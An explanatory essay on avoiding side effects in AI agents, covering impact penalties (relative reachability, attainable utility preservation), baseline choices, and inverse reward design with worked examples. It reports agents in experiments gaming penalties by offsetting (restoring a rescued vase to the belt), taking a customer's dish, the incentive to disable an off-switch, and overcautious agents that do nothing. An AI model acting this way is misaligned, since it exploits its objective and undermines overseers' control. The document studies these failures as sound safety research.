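# Side effects as a value-learning problem: inverse reward design and inference from the state of the world

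## Side effects and the penalties designed to prevent them

In research on artificial agents, a side effect is a change an agent makes to its environment that its task did not require. The standard example is a robot that breaks a vase on its way to a door. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) places this example in a small simulated room. The operator, Alice, wants the robot to go to a purple door, so she writes a reward function, a rule that gives every situation a score. The robot tries to maximize this score. Alice's rule gives points for being at the door but has no term for vases. The robot therefore takes the shortest path and walks over a vase that stands on it.

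Many side effects are harmless, such as the robot slightly wearing down the carpet, and a few are welcome. The research problem is how to prevent the harmful ones without asking Alice to think of each one beforehand. The best-known approach is to penalize the robot for any change it makes. An alternative is to have the robot infer what Alice cares about from evidence she didn't mean to give.

### Why a missing term counts as indifference

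Suppose the door is worth 10 points and every step costs 1. The path over the vase takes four steps and scores 6, while the path around it takes six steps and scores 4. The robot breaks the vase to gain 2 points, and it would do the same for a hundredth of a point. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), a survey of five research problems about accidents, makes the general point that an objective covering one aspect of a large environment implicitly gives no weight to the rest, and an agent that optimises it may cause major disruption for a tiny advantage at its task.

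Alice hadn't thought about the vase, but her reward function has no way to record that. A weight of zero on broken vases makes a room with a broken vase exactly as good as a room with a whole one. Anything she forgets therefore gets the same weight as something she considered and found unimportant.

The designer can add a term for vases to the reward, but Amodei and colleagues pointed out that the robot might cause many other kinds of damage, such as shorting out an electrical socket or damaging the walls. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), which presents a set of small test environments from DeepMind, called listing such constraints explicitly labour-intensive and brittle. In practice, designers patch the reward after each mishap, which does not prevent those that nobody has foreseen or observed yet.

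This difficulty resembles the frame problem in artificial intelligence, which John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described in 1969. A program that reasons about actions needs to know both what each action changes and what it leaves alone. Moving a box does not repaint the walls or drain the clock's battery, and the list of such non-effects has no natural end. In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) compared stating everything an action does *not* change with stating everything an agent *should* not change, since both call for the same unmanageable list. But a complete solution to the frame problem would let a robot predict perfectly which actions break a vase without giving it any reason to avoid them.

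Amodei and colleagues noted that people have usually arranged their surroundings to suit themselves, so a disruption is more likely to make things worse than better. This asymmetry makes a general remedy for side effects conceivable. Penalties on change rely on this assumption, and so does one of the methods meant to replace them.

### The formal setting

Nearly all of this research models the agent's situation as a Markov decision process, or MDP. An MDP has a set of states (everything relevant about the environment at one moment), a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward for each state. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and the optimal policy is the one with the highest expected total reward. Fixing the number of steps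 or discounting later rewards keeps that total finite.

To make rewards manageable, the designer often builds them out of features. A feature is a measured property of a state, such as the number of broken vases, and the reward is a weighted sum:

$$r(s;\theta) = \theta_1 f_1(s) + \theta_2 f_2(s) + \dots$$

Here each $f$ is a feature and each $\theta$ the weight on it. Shah and colleagues gave their room features for broken vases, for standing on a carpet and for being at each door. Alice's reward has a positive weight on the purple door and zeros elsewhere, while the reward that would express what she wants also has a negative weight on broken vases. (Somebody has already built a vase counter, in other words, and only its weight is missing. That is a considerable head start.)

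People do not optimise perfectly, so a model of Alice's behaviour must allow for mistakes. The usual choice is Boltzmann rationality, in which a person picks each option with probability proportional to the exponential of its value. If one route across the room is worth 2 points more than another, Alice takes the better one about 88 per cent of the time, but this falls to about 52 per cent if the difference is a tenth of a point.

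Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) uses that model to infer a reward from observed behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning looks for good behaviour given a reward. Suppose the robot sees Alice walk around the vase as she crosses the room. If she does not care about vases, the direct route is worth 6 to her and the detour 4, and the Boltzmann model gives the detour a probability of about 12 per cent. If she does care, and breaking the vase reduces the value of the direct route by 5 points to 1, the detour has a probability of about 95 per cent. A single detour therefore favours the hypothesis that she cares by roughly eight to one. An observer who initially considered both hypotheses equally likely should now be about 89 per cent sure that she cares.

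### Charging the agent for change

An impact penalty makes no attempt to find out whether Alice cares. It subtracts from the reward an amount that grows with how much the agent has changed. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, gave a general form that covers most of the proposals:

$$R(s_t) = R_{\text{spec}}(s_t) - \lambda \cdot d(s_t, b_t)$$

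$R_{\text{spec}}$ is the reward the designer wrote, $b_t$ is a baseline state, $d$ measures how far the current state $s_t$ is from the baseline, and $\lambda$ is the penalty per unit of distance. If breaking the vase in Alice's room counts as one unit, the direct route scores $6 - \lambda$ and the detour scores 4. An agent that maximizes this score will therefore take the detour and leave the vase intact when $\lambda$ is above 2.

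Unlike a prohibition, a penalty can be outweighed by a large enough reward. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) uses the example of making an omelette to explain why this is desirable. Breaking an egg is as irreversible as breaking a vase, so a ban on irreversible acts would rule out omelettes however much anyone wanted one. With a well-chosen penalty, the agent still breaks the eggs because the reward for the omelette is large enough, but it walks around the vase because a shortcut would gain it too little.

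Their measure of change is *relative reachability*. It counts the states that the agent could have reached from the baseline and can no longer reach, or can reach only with more effort:

$$d(s_t, b_t) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{x} \max\big(0,\; R(b_t \to x) - R(s_t \to x)\big)$$

The sum runs over all $N$ states $x$, $b_t$ is again the baseline, and $R(y \to x)$ is the reachability of state $x$ from state $y$. In the simplest version, $R(y \to x)$ is 1 if the agent can get from $y$ to $x$ in any number of steps and 0 if it cannot. A discounted version gives lower values to states that take more steps to reach. The formula measures the average loss of reachability relative to the baseline. If we ignore the robot's position, the room has two states, vase whole and vase broken. Both are reachable while the vase is whole, but breaking it makes the first unreachable, so the distance is one half.

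The averaging matters because an earlier approach, which checked only whether the agent could still return to the baseline, gave the same maximum penalty for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred. Krakovna and colleagues tested that approach in a grid where the agent has to push a box out of its way, either sideways, which it can undo, or down into a corner, which is irreversible. The earlier approach failed with every baseline they tried, while agents using relative reachability chose the sideways push with all of them.

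Alexander Turner's idea was that losing access to states matters because of what one might have done with them. In a 2018 essay, *Towards a New Impact Measure*, he equated impact with a change in the ability to achieve goals in general, and called the resulting method *attainable utility preservation*, or AUP. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, gave it a simpler form. The designer supplies some auxiliary reward functions $R_1, R_2, \dots$, and the agent keeps track of how well it could do on each of them:

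$$\text{Penalty}(s,a) = \sum_i \big|Q_{R_i}(s,a) - Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing)\big|$$

$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda\,\frac{\text{Penalty}(s,a)}{\text{Scale}(s)}$$

$Q_{R_i}(s,a)$ is the highest return the agent could expect under $R_i$ if it took action $a$ now and then pursued only $R_i$, and $\varnothing$ is the action of doing nothing. Scale is typically the sum of the $Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing)$, and dividing by it turns the penalty into a proportion. Suppose there are two auxiliary goals, putting flowers in the vase and standing at the window, and each is worth 10 if the robot does nothing this turn. Breaking the vase drops the first to 0 and leaves the second at 10. The penalty is 10 and the scale is 20, so the robot's reward falls by half of $\lambda$.

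In *Conservative Agency*, Turner and colleagues drew the auxiliary goals at random, thirty by default. Surprisingly, the agent still avoided most of the side effects in their small test grids, and in one grid five random goals were enough. Their explanation is that the abilities to achieve different goals tend to rise and fall together, so an agent that protects its ability to pursue arbitrary goals will often protect its ability to pursue the right one, even if that goal is unknown.

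AUP penalizes gains in ability as well as losses, because a penalty on losses alone would not deter an agent from disabling its off-switch. An agent that does so can achieve more of everything than it could have if switched off. Krakovna and colleagues accepted this argument but noted that penalizing every difference can interfere with desirable change more than penalizing only losses does.

### Three decisions that no designer can skip

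Every side-effect penalty needs a baseline, a measure of change and a weight, and each of these has been harder to choose than it seems.

The obvious baseline is the agent's starting state, which works as long as nothing else in the world changes. Krakovna and colleagues built a miniature sushi restaurant environment in which a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry customer. If the customer eats the dish, the starting state cannot be restored. Agents trained with a relative reachability or attainable utility penalty measured against this baseline took the dish off the belt, scoring 0 on a scale where 1 is the desired behaviour.

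The designer can instead compare the world with an inaction baseline, the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing from the beginning. The agent then has no reason to stop the customer from eating. But this baseline fails on another conveyor belt, where a vase is about to fall off the end and the agent earns a reward for rescuing it. If the agent had done nothing, the vase would have broken. An intact vase therefore counts as a deviation, and the agent is penalized for it at every step. Several versions of the penalty led the agent to lift the vase off, collect the reward and put the vase back on the belt. This behavior is called offsetting.

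A third baseline, recomputed at every step, is what would have happened had the agent skipped only its latest action. Each change is then penalized once, when the agent makes it, and the agent gains nothing by offsetting it later. In the 2018 experiments this stepwise baseline did well on both conveyor belts. Two years later Krakovna and colleagues described a case where it fails. An agent on its way to the shops opens the front door, and if the door stays open the wind will knock over a vase inside. The agent is penalized for the predicted breakage when it opens the door. After that, the baseline includes the broken vase, so the agent gains nothing by closing the door. Krakovna and colleagues recommended going back to a baseline that runs from the start of the episode. Lindner and colleagues reviewed the argument in 2021 and called offsetting an unsolved problem, because people want some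 kinds of it, such as closing the door, but not others, such as returning the vase to the belt.

Doing nothing can also cause harm. If the driver of a car on a winding road does nothing, the car crashes, and a penalty measured against that outcome would barely count coffee spilled on the seat.

What counts as a change depends on how the designer describes states. Amodei and colleagues gave the example of a spinning fan, which can be described as a constant environment or as one that is always changing. Lindner and colleagues gave a higher-stakes example, a chemical plant whose controller is rewarded for output and penalised for the mass of waste it releases. The controller will favour a reaction that produces a little toxic waste over one that produces a lot of oxygen. Making the penalty larger or smaller would not fix this, because the penalty measures the mass of the waste rather than the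 harm it does.

The designer must also choose the penalty weight $\lambda$. If it is too low, the penalty has no effect, and if it is too high, the agent does nothing. Turner and colleagues could calculate the upper limit for their own grids. Reaching the goal ends the episode and removes the agent's ability to do anything else, so the penalty equals the whole scale. The net reward for success is therefore $1 - \lambda$, and the agent never finishes if $\lambda$ is above 1. The common advice is to start with a high weight and lower it until the agent becomes useful, but Lindner and colleagues warned that the useful range can be narrow, and that a designer lowering the weight in fixed steps may jump straight from an agent that does nothing to an unsafe one.

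The published results make the penalty weight $\lambda$ look easier to choose than it is. In the 2018 experiments, Krakovna and colleagues tried eight weights between 0.1 and 300 for each penalty in each environment. They kept the weight that did best on a performance score that was hidden from the agent and encodes what the designer really wants. Someone setting up a robot in a real house has no such score, and anyone who had one could give it to the robot as its reward. How to choose $\lambda$ is still an open research question. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) starts from the AUP penalty and adjusts $\lambda$ while the system runs, using statistical calibration to bound the long-run rate of bad outcomes.

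### The dead flowers

Suppose all three decisions have gone well, and Alice's room also contains a bunch of dead flowers on a side table. She would like the robot to throw them out as it passes, which takes no extra steps, and has remembered to add 1 point for it. Throwing out the flowers is irreversible, like breaking the vase. There are now four combinations of vase and flowers, all reachable at the start, and relative reachability penalizes each plan for the share it makes unreachable.

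| Plan | Reward | Options lost | Total with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around the vase, leave the flowers | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Around the vase, bin the flowers | 5 | 1/2 | 5 − 0.5λ |
| Over the vase, leave the flowers | 6 | 1/2 | 6 − 0.5λ |
| Over the vase, bin the flowers | 7 | 3/4 | 7 − 0.75λ |

Alice wants the second plan, but the robot won't choose it at any value of $\lambda$, because the third plan has the same penalty and one more point of reward. Below $\lambda = 4$, the robot breaks the vase and throws out the flowers; above 4, it spares the vase and leaves the flowers to rot. The same problem arises with any measure that counts the two changes as equally large, because such a measure doesn't account for Alice liking only one of them.

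Shah and colleagues found a version of this problem in simulation. They replaced the vase with a toy train that Alice wants kept running, powered by batteries that nobody replenishes. When her reward included the running train, relative reachability and a simpler penalty on changed features both let the robot fetch a battery only if the penalty's weight was small, because they penalize using up a battery like any other change. When her reward covered only the door, the robot let the train stop under both penalties. It also did so with no penalty, so this second case mostly shows that a penalty cannot supply a wish the designer left out. The penalty itself caused harm only in the first case, where a large weight kept the robot from fetching a battery.

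Defenders of penalties can fairly reply that reward design is, as Turner and colleagues describe it, a game of several rounds in which people watch the agent and correct its reward. If an overly cautious agent lets the flowers die, people can fix that in the next round, but they can't undo a broken vase, so excessive caution is the less serious mistake. Researchers still disagree about how much this reply weakens the case for learning preferences.

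In their 2018 paper on side-effect penalties, Krakovna and colleagues also suggested that designers could weight the states in the sum, since people value access to some of them far more than others, and that an agent could learn these weights from human feedback. Lindner and colleagues similarly noted that a designer using AUP can choose auxiliary goals that reflect what she values, though she may misspecify those too. Both changes require a source of information about what people want.

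### What the 2016 list already contained

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* lists five approaches to side effects. The first is a penalty on distance from a baseline. The second is to learn a penalty from many tasks rather than define one, since a painting robot and a cleaning robot should both avoid knocking over the furniture. The third is to penalise influence, so that a robot would keep its bucket of water out of a room full of electronics even if it didn't plan to use the water. The paper notes that the standard measure of influence is inadequate, because it counts a button that cuts the power to a million houses as only one bit of influence.

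The other two approaches take account of what people want. In discussing multi-agent approaches, Amodei and colleagues wrote that avoiding side effects is a proxy for avoiding harm to others' interests, and that a side effect everyone likes is no problem. They pointed to cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which a human and a machine work together towards the human's goals while the machine learns what those goals are, but judged that practical systems of this kind were still a long way off. In the last approach, reward uncertainty, the agent would hold a probability distribution over many reward functions instead of a single one. Its prior would be that random changes are more likely to be bad than good, which would give it reason to avoid large effects on its environment.

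Leike and colleagues later summarised that last proposal as treating the stated reward as evidence about the true one. This goes beyond the 2016 text, which includes the uncertainty and the pessimistic prior but doesn't say what the agent should learn from the reward a designer actually writes. Amodei and colleagues also remarked that an uncertain agent still needs a baseline from which to measure change, which was already a difficulty for the earlier proposals.

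Researchers at Berkeley proposed replacing the hand-built penalty with inference about what people want. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, NeurIPS 2017) used the written reward as evidence, interpreting it in light of the environment the designer had in mind when she wrote it. Shah and colleagues (ICLR 2019) added an algorithm called Reward Learning by Simulating the Past, which uses the state in which the robot finds the room. The vase is still whole although Alice has been walking around the room for some time, and this is evidence about what she wants.

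## The designed reward as evidence about the designer's goal

The robot can treat Alice's reward function as evidence about her goal only if it has some model of how she came to write it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues adapted their model from research on which reward a designer should give an agent, which is a separate question.

### The reward design problem

Natural selection favours animals that reproduce, yet an animal looking for food is not trying to maximize its number of descendants. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, treated this difference as a design problem. They started from a learning agent, a set of candidate reward functions, a range of environments, and a fitness function that scores everything the agent does over its lifetime. The best reward function is the one that leads the agent to the highest expected fitness, and it can be very different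 from the fitness function.

In one simulation by Singh and colleagues, an agent lives on a grid of 36 cells with food in one corner and water in another. Its fitness goes up by one for every step on which it isn't hungry. Water adds nothing to fitness, but a thirsty agent cannot eat. They tried 3,240 reward functions over lifetimes of 75,000 steps, and every one that beat the best fitness-based reward included a penalty for thirst. A perfect planner would have worked out that it must drink to eat, but an agent that learns by trial and error does better with a reward that covers thirst directly. Sorg, Singh and Lewis claimed more generally, in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, that a well-designed reward can make up for an agent's limitations.

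In that research the agent is the weak party. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues kept the problem but made the designer the one who errs. Their version has four parts:

- $r^*$, the true reward, which Alice knows only in the sense that she recognises good behaviour when she sees it;
- $\tilde M$, the training environment, which is an MDP without a reward;
- $\tilde{\mathcal R}$, the set of proxy reward functions she could write;
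- $\pi(\cdot \mid \tilde r, \tilde M)$, the agent model, which gives the probability of each trajectory (a complete sequence of states and actions) for an agent that pursues the proxy $\tilde r$ in $\tilde M$.

Alice has to pick a proxy reward that will lead the agent to earn a high true reward in the training environment. *RDA* (2026) extends this formulation to systems in which a program writes the reward function from an instruction, such as a text or a video.

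### Running the problem backwards

In inverse reward design (IRD), the robot knows which proxy Alice wrote, which ones she could have written instead, and how an agent would behave under each of them in the training environment. It does not know the true reward $r^*$, so it starts with a prior distribution over candidates for $r^*$ and updates it on her choice of proxy. This gives a posterior distribution over $r^*$ rather than a single corrected version of what she wrote.

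This definition does not include the environment in which the robot must now act, because Alice wrote her reward without knowing about it. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), a theoretical paper on misspecified objectives, similarly assumes that the proxy is statistically independent of the actual environment, given the true reward. IRD also makes the proxy depend on the training environment, and without this dependence the robot could not tell which parts of the proxy to trust.

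Inverse reward design connects the proxy to the true reward by assuming that a designer is likely to write a given proxy to the extent that it produces truly good behaviour in the training environment. The proxy's weights may be badly wrong, as long as they produce good behaviour there.

In an interview on AXRP, a podcast about research on AI risk, Hadfield-Menell described how a company might develop a robot that tidies living rooms. The company builds a warehouse with as many kinds of home interior as it can think of, and its engineers adjust the reward until the robot behaves well throughout. The finished reward function is good evidence about how the robot should behave in that warehouse, but it may be very weak evidence about how it should behave in a home containing something the warehouse lacked. The conference abstract for *Inverse Reward Design* gives a similar example, in which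 a car with a reward designed for clean roads drives too fast on snow.

Inverse reinforcement learning uses Alice's behaviour as evidence of her goal, whereas IRD uses only the weights she typed. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) describes both methods with one formula, which treats any human signal as a choice from a set of options and uses a "grounding" to translate each option into robot behaviour. When Alice gives a demonstration, the options are all the trajectories she could have performed, and they need no translation. When she writes a proxy, the options are reward functions, and each one stands for the behaviour an agent would produce by maximizing it. The same weights lead to different behaviour in different environments, so this translation requires the training environment. However, Alice can write a proxy without being able to perform the task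 herself.

### The observation model

Write $\tilde\theta$ for the weights in Alice's proxy and $\theta$ for a candidate set of true weights. An agent that pursues the proxy in the training environment will collect a certain average total of each feature, for instance six cells of dirt and none of grass. If $\tilde f$ is the list of these totals, the true reward of the behaviour is their weighted sum, written $\theta \cdot \tilde f$. IRD applies the Boltzmann model to Alice's choice of a reward function instead of her choice of a route:

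$$P(\tilde\theta \mid \theta, \tilde M) \;\propto\; \exp\big(\beta\, \theta \cdot \tilde f\big)$$

The parameter $\beta$ measures how good she is at designing rewards. When $\beta$ is zero, she picks a proxy at random, and as it grows she becomes more likely to pick the best one available. Jeon and colleagues justified this Boltzmann rule by considering a person who settles for options that are, on average, within some margin of the best. The rule is the distribution that fits this description while assuming as little else as possible, and a wider margin corresponds to a lower $\beta$.

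Bayes' rule then gives the posterior over the true weights:

$$P(\theta \mid \tilde\theta, \tilde M) \;\propto\; \frac{\exp\big(\beta\, \theta \cdot \tilde f\big)}{\tilde Z(\theta)}\, P(\theta), \qquad \tilde Z(\theta) = \sum_{\theta' \in \tilde{\mathcal R}} \exp\big(\beta\, \theta \cdot f_{\theta'}\big)$$

$P(\theta)$ is the prior. The normalizing constant $\tilde Z(\theta)$ sums the same exponential over every proxy $\theta'$ that Alice could have written, each with its own feature totals $f_{\theta'}$. If the set of proxies is continuous, the sum becomes an integral.

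### Dirt, grass and lava

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues explained their method with an example in which Alice builds a robot to reach a pot of gold. She expects the robot to encounter dirt paths and grass, prefers it to stay on the dirt, and never considers that it might come across lava. The numbers that follow are illustrative and do not come from the paper.

Alice can write one of two proxies. In the training environment, proxy A sends the robot along a path of 6 dirt cells, and proxy B sends it along a shortcut of 2 dirt cells and 2 grass cells. The robot knows that each dirt cell is worth −1. It assigns equal probability to grass values of −1 and −4, and to lava values of −10, 0 and +10. $\beta$ is 1, and Alice picks proxy A.

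| True value of grass | Worth of A's path | Worth of B's path | Probability that she picks A | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −6 | −4 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| −4 | −6 | −10 | 0.98 | 0.89 |

If grass is no worse than dirt, the shortcut is better by 2 points, and Alice would pick A with probability $1/(1+e^{2})$, or 0.12. If grass is worth −4 points a cell, the dirt path is better by 4 points, and the probability is $1/(1+e^{-4})$, or 0.98. Since both values were equally likely at first, the posterior probability of −4 is $0.98/(0.98+0.12)$, or 0.89.

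Neither path crosses lava, so the value of lava cancels out of every line of this calculation, and each of its three possible values keeps its initial probability of one third. The robot can tell from these probabilities that it has learned a good deal about grass but nothing about lava. Planning, not inference, must determine what the robot should do when it meets a substance that is equally likely to be terrible, neutral or wonderful.

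A robot that took the proxy reward literally would treat the missing weight on lava as zero. The inverse reward design (IRD) posterior leaves that weight uncertain, and it uses no baseline or measure of change. Where the proxy is uninformative, however, the posterior equals the prior, which someone has to choose.

The proxy enters the formula only through the behaviour it produces. If Alice had typed −10 next to lava, the robot's beliefs about lava would be the same, because that weight would have changed nothing in a training environment without lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accepted that reward functions that lead to similar behaviour in training should count as equally likely, whichever one the designer wrote. This goes rather far, because most people would take an explicit −10 as a strong hint about what the designer wanted.

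However, because only behaviour connects the proxies to the true rewards, the two need not have the same form, as *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) pointed out. This lets Alice write a simple weighted sum while the robot considers true rewards in which features interact.

A proxy can also be uninformative about something that *was* in the training environment. Mindermann and colleagues described an assistant that buys flights. Alice would pay \$5 to avoid a layover and \$3 to avoid an overnight flight, but her first reward function covers only price, so the assistant picks a \$6 flight with a layover. She adds a penalty for layovers, and the assistant switches to the \$7 nonstop flight she wanted. She thinks she is finished, but she has forgotten overnight flights because the assistant never wrongly chose one. Her final reward function is good evidence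 that the nonstop flight was the best available, but not about whether she would pay more to avoid an overnight flight.

In the limit as $\beta$ grows without bound, Alice is a perfect designer, and her choice of A implies only that A's path is worth at least as much as B's. If $g$ is the value of a grass cell, then $-6 \ge -2 + 2g$, so $g$ is at most −2, but the inequality does not constrain the value of lava.

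### When the oversight was in the training room

All this depends on Alice having approved the behaviour she saw. Suppose the training environment is the earlier room with the vase, where the direct route scores 6 if she doesn't care about the vase and 1 if she does, and the detour scores 4 either way. She can write a reward that covers only the door, which leads to the direct route, or one with a vase penalty, which leads to the detour. She writes the first. With $\beta$ at 1, the probability of this choice is about 0.88 if she doesn't care about the vase and 0.05 if she does. A robot that started with even odds would end up about 95 per cent sure that she doesn't care.

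If Alice watched the robot crush the vase and left the reward unchanged, the robot can reasonably conclude that she doesn't mind. If she never ran the test, or wasn't watching, that conclusion is wrong, and the robot is now more confident in it than before. Inverse reward design (IRD) protects against side effects involving things that were absent from the training environment. But if the designer overlooked something that was present and affected the robot's behaviour there, IRD counts the oversight as approval. A large enough impact penalty would have kept the robot from crushing the vase in either case.

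The remedy that suggests itself is more training environments. Suppose Alice also designs a reward for a second park, where the robot can walk around over 6 dirt cells or cut across 2 dirt cells and 1 lava cell, and she writes a proxy that sends it around. The going-around proxy has a probability of 0.998 if lava is worth −10, 0.018 if it is worth 0, and less than one in a million if it is worth +10. The posterior for −10 rises from one third to 0.98. (But to build this park, Alice has to think of lava.)

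In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018) had the designer write a separate reward for each training environment. The robot infers the true reward by multiplying the likelihoods of these rewards, assuming that she wrote each one independently given the true reward. They tested the method on people in grid worlds and with a robot arm. Writing separate rewards took participants 51.4 per cent less time on average than writing a single reward for all environments. The robot's behaviour in new environments also lost 69.8 per cent less true reward, relative to the best possible behaviour there.

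These numbers are encouraging for the observation model, since the combined rewards would hardly have worked so well if people's proxies had been poor evidence. But the researchers in the grid-world study needed a known true reward to score against, so they showed each of the 30 participants the ideal path and asked for a reward that would reproduce it. The participants therefore didn't have to work out what good behaviour was, which is where Alice goes wrong in the room with the vase.

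### Why the normalizing constant is hard to compute

In the park example, everything the robot learns about grass comes from the normalizing constant $\tilde Z$. A's path contains no grass, so its true reward is −6 whether grass is worth −1 or −4, and the numerator is $e^{-6}$ in both cases. But $\tilde Z$ also depends on B, the alternative Alice turned down. If grass is worth −1, B would have been much better than A, which makes $\tilde Z$ about eight times as large as it would be at −4, and the choice of A correspondingly less likely.

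The normalizing constant also cancels any bonus that applies equally to every trajectory. If a candidate reward gives every trajectory 100 extra points, its exponential and its normalizing constant grow by the same factor. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that shifting all features by a fixed amount leaves the posterior unchanged. Alice's choice is therefore evidence about how trajectories compare with each other, but not about their absolute level.

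With two proxies the sum has two terms, but the weights of a realistic reward function can take infinitely many values, so the robot can't add up the terms one by one. Each term also requires $f_{\theta'}$, the feature totals that an agent would collect by pursuing $\theta'$, which means solving a complete planning problem for every proxy Alice might have written. Statisticians call a likelihood with these two nested difficulties doubly intractable. The robot can't leave out the sum, which is the likelihood's normalizing constant, because it differs from one candidate $\theta$ to the next.

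Mindermann and colleagues noted that an agent's behaviour under a proxy does not depend on what the true reward is. The robot can therefore save computation by planning once for each proxy, storing the trajectories, and reusing them to evaluate every candidate true reward. They still had to cut their set of possible rewards from a million to ten thousand before they could run the exact calculation.

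Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed two approximations. The simpler one, Sample-Z, draws a limited number of weight vectors $\theta_1, \theta_2, \dots$, plans for each, and adds up their exponentials in place of the full sum:

$$\hat Z(\theta) = \exp\big(\beta\, \theta \cdot f_\theta\big) + \sum_i \exp\big(\beta\, \theta \cdot f_i\big)$$

The extra term at the front covers the case where the designer writes down the candidate $\theta$ itself. *Inverse Reward Design* includes it because it helped in practice. It probably helped because a small random sample may contain no proxy that does well under $\theta$. The sum would then be too small, and Alice's choice would look better than it was.

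The other approximation, MaxEnt-Z, borrows the normalizing constant of maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, a standard method for learning from demonstrations. It sums over the trajectories $\xi$ that are possible in the training environment instead of over proxies:

$$Z(\theta) = \Big(\sum_{\xi} \exp\big(\theta \cdot f(\xi)\big)\Big)^{\beta}$$

This inference can be interpreted as ordinary inverse reinforcement learning on imagined demonstrations. The robot works out how an agent pursuing Alice's proxy would behave in training, then treats that behaviour as if she had demonstrated it $\beta$ times. The better the robot believes Alice is at designing rewards, the larger $\beta$ is.

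If the two paths in the park are the only ones possible and $\beta$ is 1, both constants have the same two terms and both methods give 0.89. With $\beta$ at 2, MaxEnt-Z counts the dirt path as two demonstrations, which squares the odds of about 8 to 1 and gives a posterior of 0.985 for expensive grass. The exact formula gives 0.982. The approximation is close because, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues remarked, the point of IRD is that a proxy is merely a statement about what behaviour is good in the training environment, so replacing the proxy with that behaviour loses little.

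### The proxies she could have written

The two constants can give different posteriors depending on which proxies the designer could have written. Suppose Alice could have written ten, nine of which lead to the dirt path and one to the shortcut. The probability that she chooses a particular one of the nine is 0.061 if the true penalty for grass is small and 0.111 if it is large. The posterior probability of a large penalty drops from 0.89 to 0.65. This makes sense if she really was choosing among ten, because a careless designer would probably have ended up with the dirt path anyway. MaxEnt-Z counts paths rather than proxies, so its posterior stays at 0.89.

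Nobody observes the set of proxies the designer was choosing from. Jeon and colleagues warned that, when choices are implicit, a robot that is wrong about a person's options will draw the wrong conclusion from her choice. IRD has no baseline or penalty weight to set, but its user must supply a prior, a value of $\beta$ and a set of alternative proxies, and the example shows that the set of proxies can matter a lot.

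In one respect, these choices are easier than the ones that impact penalties require. Researchers can watch people design rewards to learn how often they pick a poor reward and which rewards they consider. The right penalty weight $\lambda$, however, depends on how much Alice values whatever the robot might disturb, which nobody has told the robot. The prior is harder to defend with such studies, because it can't be estimated from designers' past choices when it concerns a substance that no designer has thought of.

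### The analogy with "some" and "not all"

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared IRD to pragmatics, the study of how listeners get from the literal meaning of a sentence to what the speaker meant by it. Someone who hears that some of the apples are red usually concludes that not all of them are. The sentence would still be literally true if all of them were red, but a speaker who knew that would have said "all." The listener reasons from the word the speaker didn't use, just as the inference about grass relied on the proxy Alice rejected.

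Linguists and psychologists have a mathematical model of this, and Goodman and Stuhlmüller applied it to this sentence in *Knowledge and Implicature* (2013). Suppose there are three apples, and the number of red ones is equally likely to be one, two or three. A listener who takes "some" literally gives three red apples a probability of one third. Suppose also that the speaker chooses each true description with probability proportional to the probability this literal listener would give the actual number after hearing it. If all three are red, that probability is 1 for "all" and one third for "some", so she says "all" three times out of four. If one or two are red, "some" is the only true option. A listener who knows how she chooses, and hears "some", gives three red apples a probability of $\tfrac14 / (\tfrac14 + 1 + 1)$, or one ninth.

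IRD has the same layers. The literal listener corresponds to an agent that maximizes the reward it is given. The speaker corresponds to a designer who chooses a reward with such an agent in mind, and the listener who reasons about the speaker corresponds to the IRD robot.

The closest parallel to the lava is an experiment by Goodman and Stuhlmüller. Fifty people each read three of six short stories with the same structure. In one, Laura has received three letters of a kind that almost always contains a cheque. She says on the phone how many letters she has looked at and that some of the letters have cheques inside. Participants then divided 100 dollars in bets over the possible numbers. When the speaker had looked at all three objects, participants bet much less on three than on two. This difference disappeared when the speaker had looked at only one or two. The comparison excludes trials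 in which participants did not believe that the speaker knew as much or as little as the report implied. Laura's "some" doesn't suggest "not all" if she hasn't opened the third letter, because she doesn't know what is in it. For the same reason, a zero weight on lava isn't evidence of what the designer wants if the designer never saw lava.

Other experiments have mostly found the same result. *The Cost of the Epistemic Step* describes a reading-time study that also found it, but another that partly supports a rival theory, in which "not all" is part of the grammar of "some" and needs no reasoning about the speaker. IRD does not depend on which theory is right, because a robot can do this reasoning whether or not people do.

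The analogy with speech is imperfect. Speakers generally know that their listeners infer more than the literal meaning, and they choose their words accordingly. In the IRD model, Alice writes her reward for an agent that will take it literally, but the robot that receives it infers what she meant. On AXRP, the interviewer Daniel Filan asked what would happen if Alice found this out, since her best choice of reward would then probably change, and so would the robot's best interpretation of it. Hadfield-Menell agreed that the two could keep adjusting to each other, but thought that a designer who realises something is missing would do better to add it to the training environment. He also said that the model leaves out the information in the designer's choice of training environment, since designers tend to include what they consider important. A robot that took this into account could learn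 something from the fact that Alice's park had grass in it.

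## Acting on an uncertain reward

In Alice's park, inverse reward design (IRD) left the robot with three equally likely values for a lava cell: −10, 0 and +10. These beliefs alone don't keep the robot out of the lava, because some reasonable ways of choosing a route would still take it across.

Suppose the test environment offers two routes to the gold. The crossing takes 2 dirt cells and 2 lava cells, and the detour takes 6 dirt cells. Each dirt cell is worth −1. Both routes end at the same gold, so its value doesn't affect which route is better.

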